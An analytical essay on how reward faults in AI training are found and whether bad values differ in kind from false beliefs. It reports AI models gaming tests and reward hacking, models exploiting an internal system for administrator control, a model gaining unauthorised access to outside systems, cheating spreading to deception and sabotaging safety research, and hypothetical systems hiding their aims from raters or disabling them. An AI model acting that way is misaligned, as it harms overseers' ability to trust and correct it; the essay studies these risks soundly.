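OpenAI's models had a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which took much longer to explain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to check for those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming.

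The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned these creatures with outputs from the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them.

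That reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's outputs in later training, which strengthened the habit. It retired the nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first clear sign of the problem, and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress this. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* notes that Wired had reported on the instruction before OpenAI published its explanation.

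OpenAI contrasts the habit of mentioning goblins with bugs that cause an evaluation score to collapse. One goblin in an answer does no harm, so there was no collapse to investigate. People could trace the habit because "goblin" is a rare word and easy to count. If the same reward had favoured slightly overconfident answers, nobody could have found them by searching for a word, and the cause would probably have taken longer to find.

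### Rewards connected to the wrong thing

Sometimes designers choose a sensible reward but the training software applies it to the wrong part of a model's output. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to look for cheating. They usually try to keep it from affecting the reward, because otherwise a model can earn more by making its reasoning look innocent. Rogero cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning could learn to disguise that reasoning while still cheating.

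Anthropic has made this mistake more than once, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts. One technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. It went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of its training. For the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of training episodes, according to a summary on the investment site Webull. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

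Exposure doesn't prove that Claude learned to disguise its reasoning. But if Claude did learn this, its reasoning would look cleaner, and a monitor would count that as an improvement.

Some conduct faults are noticed quickly. In another case that Webull summarises, a bug in the training data taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours, when Anthropic only meant to teach it to flag them. Anthropic caught and fixed the problem during training.

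Misconduct can also continue until it breaks something. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control. OpenAI kept training the models while their exploits were succeeding, which reinforced the behaviour. It found out only when this activity crashed the system in early July, the kind of event that usually exposes a fault in skill.

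Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a longer delay. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a security evaluation. It had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three similar incidents, but it missed the January one, which was in a set of transcripts it hadn't realised also involved internet access. It found that incident in August, after assembling transcripts to share with METR. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious.

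### When cheating spreads to other conduct

A faulty reward for skill can damage conduct too. The best-known evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025), which studied a model that learned to cheat on coding rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a related study, describes one such cheat, in which a program ends itself before any test has run and returns the code that means "success", so the testing software counts it as a pass.

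According to Rogero's summary of the results, learning to cheat drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. In coding, the model was rewarded for passing tests, so a developer who watched only that reward would have thought the model was getting better at its job.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training (RLHF), which made the problem harder to see. It removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have concluded that the training had worked.

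A more effective remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but it is less likely to misbehave in other ways, possibly because a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so training does not reward it for defying them. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only alongside other protections.

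Khalifa and colleagues tried the same method on two Qwen models in their arithmetic task. During training, the prompt told the models that they could rewrite the test to accept any answer, and they cheated nearly every time. Once the researchers removed that sentence from the prompt, the cheating almost disappeared. They measured only cheating, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to deception or sabotage.

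Other work has found limits to such remedies. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common interventions can merely confine bad behaviour to particular contexts, where a general test may miss it. *Shallow Beliefs* finds that training a model on artificial documents does not stop misconduct from spreading once the model has learned to cheat.

Training a model to have good principles can make its later cheating harder to detect. Khursheed and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow a short constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. It still learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of its cheating than they did for the original model trained in the same environments. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models with and without a constitution for answering harmful requests rewritten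 as mathematics problems. The models with a constitution often reasoned that their rules didn't apply, as when one argued that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". They reasoned this way before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model.

### METR's doubt about its own methods

If conduct faults are hard to notice, a reassuring assessment may also be weak evidence that they are absent. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. METR examined this part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because safeguards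 or alignment training had worked. They were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk.

This doubt matters because a verdict of "low" is weak evidence if the review would usually reach it even when the risk is high. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The review returns a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" verdict then reduces the reviewer's estimate only to about 17%. If the review returned "low" in just 10% of high-risk cases, the verdict would reduce the estimate to about 3%.

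The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic has acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour is still hard to find before release, and that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

### A skill fault that lasted

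Faulty rewards for skill can also go unnoticed for a long time. Researchers have trained coding agents on SWE-Gym, a public collection of software repairs, since at least 2025. An audit of SWE-Gym in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) found that 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks judged, or 55%, had a test that rejected correct fixes.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared every check in the tests with the task's description. When either model flagged a check, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the description and ran the tests on them. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. For example, one hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the description didn't give. In one group of eight training attempts, every program added a warning, but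 only the two that reproduced the original sentence passed.

These faults were easy to mistake for difficulty because developers tend to assume that a task is too hard when a model fails every attempt. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74% of the tasks their model never solved were faulty, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When they added one missing requirement to the description of an unsolved task, the model's successes rose from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

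Discarding tasks that a model never solves, as developers often do, removes few of the faults that affect training. Under GRPO, a group of attempts with identical scores doesn't change the weights, so the never-solved tasks did little harm. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups that did change the weights, and developers who discard only never-solved tasks keep these.

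Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the faults by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 512 of the original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The audited tasks led to scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks. On one of these, training on the original tasks gave no improvement. But a low held-out score doesn't show what caused it, and a developer who had only the original tasks would have had no better result to compare it with. The experiment used one model and three runs for each set of tasks.

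Held-out tests can have the same fault as the training tests. About 26% of the distinct programs that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these wrong programs made no detectable difference to held-out scores. But the held-out benchmarks also accept some wrong programs of this kind, so they couldn't have shown whether the model had stopped writing them. In the earlier experiment with leaky Python tests, by contrast, stricter tests graded the final programs.

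### Counting only the faults people find

The dated cases don't divide neatly into fast discoveries about skill and slow ones about conduct.

| Case | Damaged | What exposed it | Who found it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's kernels | Skill | Code that ran slower than claimed | Outside users | Days |
| GPT-4o update | Conduct | Obvious flattery | Users and OpenAI | Days |
| Goblins | Style | A rare word | Users and employees | About four months to trace the cause |
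| Rewards that depended on reasoning | Possibly conduct | An internal finding | Anthropic | Long enough to affect several models |
| SWE-Gym tests | Skill | A deliberate audit | Outside researchers | More than a year |

The GPT-4o fault affected conduct, but hundreds of millions of people used the product, and many could recognise flattery from a single conversation. The SWE-Gym faults affected skill but looked like ordinary model failures. These cases suggest that a fault's visibility matters more than whether it affects skill or conduct. Skill faults could still be noticed sooner on average if they are usually more visible, but five cases are too few to establish that.

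The table also leaves out every fault that nobody has found, which can make the difference between the two kinds look much smaller than it is. Suppose many skill faults and an equal number of conduct faults entered training a year ago, and that each kind has a constant chance of discovery per day. Skill faults take 100 days to find on average and conduct faults take 1,000. By now people have found about 97% of the skill faults, after an average of 90 days, but only 31% of the conduct faults, after an average of 171 days. Anyone who compared only the known cases would conclude that conduct faults take about twice as long to find, when they actually take ten times as long.

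Publication probably skews the comparison in the same direction. When a broken test stops a training run in its first hour, an engineer repairs it and nobody writes a paper. The skill faults that become public are therefore likely to be the embarrassing or long-lasting ones. But neither bias proves that many conduct faults remain undiscovered. The SWE-Gym faults also went unnoticed until somebody looked, and other collections may have similar ones.

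A fair comparison would start with faults whose dates are known. An organisation could plant faulty rewards of both kinds in a test version of its training process, without telling the staff who look for problems. The faults would need to be equally common and raise the reward by similar amounts. The organisation would record when someone first noticed strange behaviour and when someone traced it to the reward, because those dates can be far apart, as they were with the goblins. A fault that nobody had found after a year would stay in the analysis as one that lasted at least a year.

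Audits of existing rewards could provide further evidence, because auditors can count faults without waiting for an accident to reveal them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, checked 1,968 tasks from five collections and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description. To audit rewards for conduct, people would first have to agree on a standard, then apply it without relying on the raters or judging models that produced the reward.

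## Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

People who argue about the belief–value asymmetry disagree about whether auditing skill and auditing conduct differ in degree or in kind. If the difference is one of degree, values are just harder to measure than facts, and better measurements would close the gap. If it is one of kind, some gap would remain however well developers measured.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the asymmetry in a forum exchange, writing that reality "bites back" when an AI system has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A flaw in reasoning that stops a system from learning biochemistry will probably make it worse at economics too, whereas caring less about people needn't make it worse at either subject. Developers can therefore teach a system to reason, give it some basic knowledge and let it work out the state of the economy. They have no such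 shortcut for making it want a particular economic outcome.

A commenter replied that reality bites back through whatever loss function developers choose. If half of the examples in training and testing reward the right conduct, a bad preference costs the system as much as a false belief does. Bensinger answered with an imaginary system that is supposed to play Atari video games well and to make as much diamond as possible. He agreed that training can push the system towards wanting diamond, but saw three ways in which this push falls short:

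- The system might want something unrelated, such as calculating digits of pi, and believe that making diamond is the best way to get it. It would score as well as a system that wants diamond.
- Whatever makes the system better at one Atari game tends to make it better at others, but doesn't make it care more about diamond.
- A system that has learned part of the goal, such as liking carbon atoms, is under no extra pressure to learn the rest.

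Each answer supports a different premise of the belief–value argument, and the premises don't hold up equally well.

### Penalties for false beliefs and for bad conduct

The argument begins with the premise that training penalises false beliefs. On this point the commenter's reply fits how training works. If developers give conduct a share $\lambda$ of the loss, the model's weights $\theta$ change to lower

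$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{facts}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{conduct}}(\theta)$$

and gradient descent treats both terms in the same way. The weights change by the same amount whether a penalty came from a failed test or from a person's thumbs-down.

A false belief also goes unpenalised if no measurement detects it, as happened with the program that deleted every letter. During training, then, both false beliefs and bad values are penalised only through measurements. The difference is one of degree, because the evidence in earlier sections suggests that measurements usually work better for facts.

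Another commenter pointed out that a system with bad values can face consequences outside training too, because people may modify or destroy it if its goals threaten theirs. But they can do this only if they notice the goals and still have the power to act. The threat also gives the system as much reason to hide its goals as to change them.

### Skill from a badly designed loss

The next premise is that corrections to beliefs converge, so a correction in one area helps in others. A researcher at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, developed this point in a 2026 essay. Training environments are rarely what their designers think they are, because data contain errors and programs contain bugs. General ability still helps, because it lowers almost any loss. If designers accidentally trained a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, the model would learn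 little about the weather but would still know more than before.

The essay finds nothing comparable for values. Faulty feedback might reward agreeableness more than sincerity, which would teach a different value rather than a rough version of the right one. Even accurate scores for mathematics could work against a good value. A model with human-like empathy might spend some effort wondering whether solving millions of calculus problems is the best thing to do, and so lose out to a model with a stranger goal that stays on task. The original argument is only that nothing pushes a model towards the goal its designers intended, but if the essay is right, training can push the model away from that goal.

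The claim about skill has exceptions, because a bad verifier may teach very little. When a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", models ended up solving at most 2% of their sums. The essay partly allows for such cases, because it says that beating a good verifier takes intelligence.

Behavior learned on one task can also carry over to others. Models that learned to cheat on coding rewards went on to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The commenter who replied to Bensinger expected good behavior to spread the same way, so a system trained not to throw coffee at someone who asks for it would also learn something about not killing people who ask for a cure for cancer.

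But skills and conduct probably carry over for different reasons. Arithmetic is useful in both physics and accounting because of how the world works, and no instruction to a model could change that. Cheating and sabotage may go together only because they are associated in the text that models learn from, and developers weakened that link by telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable. Values can therefore converge in training, but developers can more easily change what they converge on, whether deliberately or by mistake.

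### Goals that earn the same score

Bensinger's pi-seeking system is an extreme example of the premise that many goals earn the same score. In ordinary cases, developers can separate two goals by adding examples. If the goals lead to different behaviour in a fraction $f$ of situations, the chance that $N$ randomly chosen examples include at least one of those situations is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If $f$ is one in 10,000 and there are 50,000 examples, the chance is 99.3%. The same formula applies to a false belief that matters only in rare situations, so goals and beliefs are alike up to this point.

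The formula doesn't help if the pi-seeking system makes diamond whenever it thinks someone might be scoring it, because $f$ is then zero during training, however many examples developers add. An agent that knows its own aim can conceal it in this way, but it can't deliberately conceal an error it is unaware of. A web agent that is wrong about refunds, for example, will make its mistake as readily in a test as in a real shop.

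That doesn't show that training would produce a pi-seeking system. Such a system has to spend some effort repeatedly working out that making diamond serves its goal. If small distractions can lead training to select against an empathetic model, as the Goodfire essay supposes, they should count against the pi-seeker too. Training may therefore favour a model that seeks diamond for its own sake, though perhaps only slightly.

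### Learning the rest of a goal

Bensinger uses his carbon example to support the premise that nothing moves a model from a goal that scores well to the one its designers intended. This is his least convincing answer, because graphite is also carbon. If developers reward diamond but not graphite, a system that merely likes carbon will lose reward, and training will refine its goal. The commenter gave the example of a system that has learned not to lie but hasn't learned that lying to Nazis is all right. It will receive a penalty when that exception comes up, and its values will improve through finer and finer corrections, much as a robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk. But each correction depends on somebody supplying the case and scoring it properly.

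Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argues that scoring an outcome takes less ability than bringing it about. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small component to a much larger language model, and it works well. A judge that is unsure can safely assume an outcome is bad, whereas an agent that has to act needs a more precise way of handling uncertainty. Verifying a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. And because people discuss their values so much, Millidge expects a model to learn those values largely as a by-product of learning to predict text.

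Most of this is evidence that a model can know what people value. Defenders of the asymmetry already accept this, since what people want is a fact about the world that a model can learn through prediction. The evidence that a trained judge is reliable is weaker. Public reward models preferred answers that agreed with a user's false belief on roughly a third of questions. Caution would have helped on those questions only if the reward models had also indicated high uncertainty. The comparison with children is weaker still, since a child who knows what she wants may be poor at judging what somebody else wants.

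Millidge concedes that a policy optimised directly against a reward model could find the model's weaknesses, especially if the policy is much more powerful. Earlier sections describe policies that did this.

AI researcher Quintin Pope also disputes the asymmetry, arguing that human evolution, the precedent Yudkowsky and Soares used, is a poor one. Evolution acted on the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and built-in rewards, much as training code sets up an AI model's learning. Evolution could not directly adjust what a person learned to want, whereas gradient descent changes the weights that store a model's learned behaviour. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it, but the concept of human values does appear in an AI model's training text.

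Pope adds that comparing ancient humans with modern ones is more like comparing two models trained on different data than watching one trained system move to new conditions, because each generation learns afresh from its surroundings. Modern people like ice cream because eating it activates their reward circuits. His lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

This greatly weakens the evolutionary precedent but doesn't affect the other arguments for the asymmetry. The advice also works only if developers recognise a bad action when they score it. Pope grants this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions they don't fully understand. He also thinks training good values differs from computer security because no adversary is searching for flaws in the method. But training searches for flaws without anyone intending it to, since it strengthens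 whatever scores well.

### When conditions change

The last premise is that a capable system will act in situations far from its training, where different goals lead to different behaviour. *Quick takes on AI is easy to control*, a reply to an essay by Pope and Nora Belrose, forecasts that AI systems will easily predict what people want, but will care about things that match those wants only within a narrow range of conditions and abilities.

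In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained versions of a model on documents meant to make them either aligned or misaligned. It did this during midtraining, a stage between initial training on text and later training on how to behave. The documents affected behaviour on tests that resembled them, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the two versions scored about the same. The experiment tested one model and one kind of training, and OpenAI has had more encouraging results from reinforcing beneficial behaviour in realistic tasks.

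Skills can also fail in new conditions, as the pneumonia models did with unfamiliar scans. If there is a difference of kind, it is in what a system does afterward, because it may be able to notice and correct its own factual mistakes.

### The wrong logarithm

The Goodfire essay gives an example of such a repair. Suppose a fault in the training data has taught a model that answers to problems about logarithms almost always begin with a 2. Asked for the natural logarithm of 50, which is about 3.912, it writes 2.912. The model could discover the mistake by working backwards, since raising $e$ to the power 2.912 gives about 18.4 instead of 50. Or it might use the number in a program that models a suspension bridge in a storm and get absurd results. Because its goal is a working program, it has a reason to trace the error.

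Now suppose that training meant to teach the model niceness also rewarded flattery by accident. The model has come to value both things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices the desire for dependence, whether it tries to remove that desire depends on what else it wants. It might give up the flattery, give up the niceness, or combine them into something new. No event like the bridge program's failure shows it which desire was the mistake.

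The essay compares this with humans. Adrenaline once helped people escape from tigers, but it can ruin a mathematics exam, so people try to stay calm. Yet few people feel a need to correct the mismatch that contraception has created between sex and reproduction.

The essay concludes from such examples that physics and logic are "an omnipresent supervisor you cannot hack or escape". That is true of a real bridge but not of training, which changes a model's weights in response to a score from an instrument, a program or a person. If the model's tests include only calm weather, or contain an error that cancels the wrong logarithm, the model can get full reward and training will strengthen the mistake. Physics determines how the bridge would behave in a storm, but calm-weather tests don't measure that, so it cannot affect the weights.

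An agent that checks its own work is in a better position. It can read an error message, repeat the calculation another way and think of tests its trainers never included. But it still depends on instruments, as the OPERA physicists did, and its corrections may be temporary. A language model's weights don't usually change while it works on a task, so after fixing one logarithm it may make the same mistake in the next task. That tendency goes away only if later training rewards the corrected attempts. The "supervisor" is therefore hard to escape when an agent keeps looking for its mistakes, has good instruments and can retain what it learns.

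### Three questions about an error

The debate conflates three questions about an error: how many independent measurements could expose it, whether the learner's own aims give it a reason to correct the error, and whether any fact would count as the correction. The answers don't neatly separate beliefs from values.

| Error | Independent measurements | Learner's own reason to correct it | A fact that would settle it |
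|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong logarithm | A great many | Yes, if it needs the right answer | Yes |
| A false belief about refunds | Few, if the agent only makes purchases | Only if a task comes to involve refunds | Yes |
| Deleting another team's files | Several, including storage records and complaints | Only if it cares about the team or the penalty | Yes, given a clear rule |
| Flattering users | Some, though users' own ratings can mislead | Only if it cares whether they are right | Yes, where the user is mistaken about a fact |
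| Giving too little weight to future generations | Hardly any | Only if it cares about getting this right | Disputed |

The number of measurements is a matter of degree. Developers have more ways to detect deleted files than to detect an agent's false belief about refunds if the belief never affects the agent's work. The theorems on world models don't rule out such a belief.

### A learner sealed inside a simulator

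If a learner has spent its whole existence in a simulator where robots slide along any wall they touch, it may believe that real robots do the same. Its measurements all support this belief because they come from the same faulty program. The computer running the simulator obeys physics, but the learner can find nothing to contradict its belief about real walls, so that belief is as safe from correction as any value.

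Suppose the learner is now given a real body and keeps learning. The first wall it touches stops it, so if its goal requires moving around, it has a reason to correct its beliefs about walls. But suppose it had also learned to aim for the end of a corridor, when its designers wanted it to deliver a parcel there. Learning in the real world gives it no reason to change that aim. It will find a better way along the corridor and leave the parcel behind.

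Poor measurements can keep a learner from correcting a false belief. With better measurements, it can correct the belief without anyone rewarding it for doing so. But the learner's aim stays the same until someone else intervenes.

### A perfect rater

In the opposite thought experiment, values have the best measurements imaginable. A perfect rater always knows what the developers would want after full reflection, can't be deceived or flattered, and scores everything the system does in training. This would prevent most of the failures described in earlier sections. For example, flattery and programs that pass their tests by a trick would lose reward.

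The pi-seeking system would still get a perfect score, because the rater scores its actions and not its reasons for them. If the rater also kept scoring every action after training, the system might go on making diamond forever, and its real aim would never matter. The harm a hidden aim can do would then depend on how much of the system's behaviour the rater covers, which is again a matter of degree.

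An exception is an action that ends the rating. If the system disables the rater, or kills the people who act on the scores, a low score comes too late. Bensinger noted separately that developers can't give a system a thumbs-down for destroying the world. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith treats a similar problem as central, namely that developers can't safely and directly test whether they have given a powerful system the right motivations.

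Some false beliefs are just as dangerous to test. Nobody can safely release a virus to find out whether a system was right to call it harmless. But a system that wants to avoid an epidemic has a reason to look for indirect evidence first and to tell people if it is unsure, while one that wants to disable its rater has a reason to keep quiet about it.

### An agent that knows its code is broken

Suppose two coding agents submit the same program, which passes every test but crashes for a customer a week later. One agent believed the program worked, while the other knew it was broken and was only trying to pass the tests.

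The honest agent learns something new from the crash. If it wants to write working programs, it will fix this one and perhaps test the next one more carefully. The cheating agent already has what it wanted, and it expected a crash, so its beliefs need no correction. As with tampering, the cheating depended on those beliefs being true.

Developers can respond by lowering the cheating agent's reward for programs that crash. Further training might then teach it to write programs that work, or only to avoid the kinds of crash that customers report. Either way, the crash changes the agent's behaviour only because other people wanted the program to work and added a new measurement that penalises crashes, whereas they could have just forwarded the error message to the honest agent.

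Both agents had the same scores in training and the same crashes. A developer who looks only at these can't tell which agent needs better information and which needs a different goal.

### Whether an aim can correct itself

This part of the difference seems to be one of kind, because beliefs and aims have different roles. A false belief can make an agent fail by its own standards, but an aim supplies those standards, so it can't fail them merely because it differs from what someone else wanted. Bensinger illustrated this with an imaginary pill that would replace one agent's preferences with another's. An agent would generally refuse the pill, because the result would be worse by its current preferences.

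He also listed exceptions, such as an agent that wants its preferences to become more like someone else's. *Alignment*, a forum post, proposes giving an AI system roughly this sort of aim, which is to do what a particular person would have wanted after careful consideration. If the system misjudged that person's wishes, it would have made a factual mistake by its own standards and would have a reason to find out more. Most errors about values would then correct themselves in the same way as the wrong logarithm.

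Developers would still have to give the system that aim. If training instead produced a system that tries to do whatever the person would approve of when asked, the system would have a reason to learn what wins approval, including which facts to leave out, but no reason to replace its aim with the intended one. The Goodfire essay makes the same objection to relying on a system's wish to share its trainers' values, because training must first instil that wish firmly enough to govern what the system does.

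An aim that refers to people's wishes therefore reduces the developers' task but doesn't remove it. They would no longer have to specify everything people care about, but they would have to get one short instruction right without the system's help. The need to get something right unaided is not a matter of degree, although the amount they must get right is.

Agents don't always correct their false beliefs either. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent had an incentive to cut itself off from the truth, and an agent has no reason to correct a belief that makes no difference to its goals. The contrast is sharpest between an agent's final goals and the beliefs it needs to achieve them.

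### Whether a fact can correct a value

A fact can settle whether the natural logarithm of 50 begins with a 2 or a 3, but whether a fact could show that a value is wrong depends on what "wrong" means.

If calling a value "wrong" means that the developers didn't intend it, there is often a fact about whether it is wrong, because the developers can say which values they wanted. The critics are right that, in this sense, values have a standard outside the system, just as beliefs do.

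That standard can fail, though. People say different things at different times, and what they choose when tired may not match what they endorse on reflection. An observer has to decide which of these counts as what the person really wants, and measuring the person can't settle that. Developers may also have no view yet about a situation they have never imagined, whereas a planet has a definite mass even if nobody has thought about it.

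If "wrong" means morally bad, the answer depends on an old philosophical dispute over moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Bensinger doubts that advanced minds would converge on human values, because he thinks those values look like an accident of how one species evolved. He compares them to a taste for vanilla ice cream, which nobody expects every advanced alien species to share.

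Another forum commenter expects more convergence, with many kinds of learner arriving at a similar way of reasoning about values. The commenter argues that a learner picking up values in many different situations will find that they conflict. To act consistently, it has to weigh them against one another, propose a general rule, search for cases where the rule gives an unacceptable result, and revise it, much as moral philosophers do. But agents can share this method and still disagree about which results are unacceptable. A learner that cares only about digits of pi could revise its rules carefully and end up with a better plan for calculating them.

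Even if moral facts exist, a system might know them and not care. A cheating agent can agree that cheating is wrong and cheat anyway. It would then know that its aim was bad but have no reason to change, unless knowing that something is wrong always provides some motivation to avoid it, which philosophers also dispute.

### What each side must concede

Those who see only a difference of degree have a good case about training. Penalties can shape conduct as directly as skill, and developers can add measurements where they have too few. But a system with a false belief will often help developers find the error if it needs the truth for something it wants, while a system with a wrong final aim ordinarily won't help them find it and may work against them. This difference matters most when people can no longer check the system's work themselves, because they then depend on the system to report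 its own errors.

Those who see a difference of kind between false beliefs and bad values must concede that reality corrects a model's beliefs during training only when a measurement detects the error. Otherwise, a false belief can last as long as a bad value. They must also accept that what people want is a fact a system can learn, and that a system that cared about this fact would have its own reason to correct most of its mistakes about values. Their argument is then about how to make a system care and confirm that it does, a problem that giving the system more knowledge doesn't solve.
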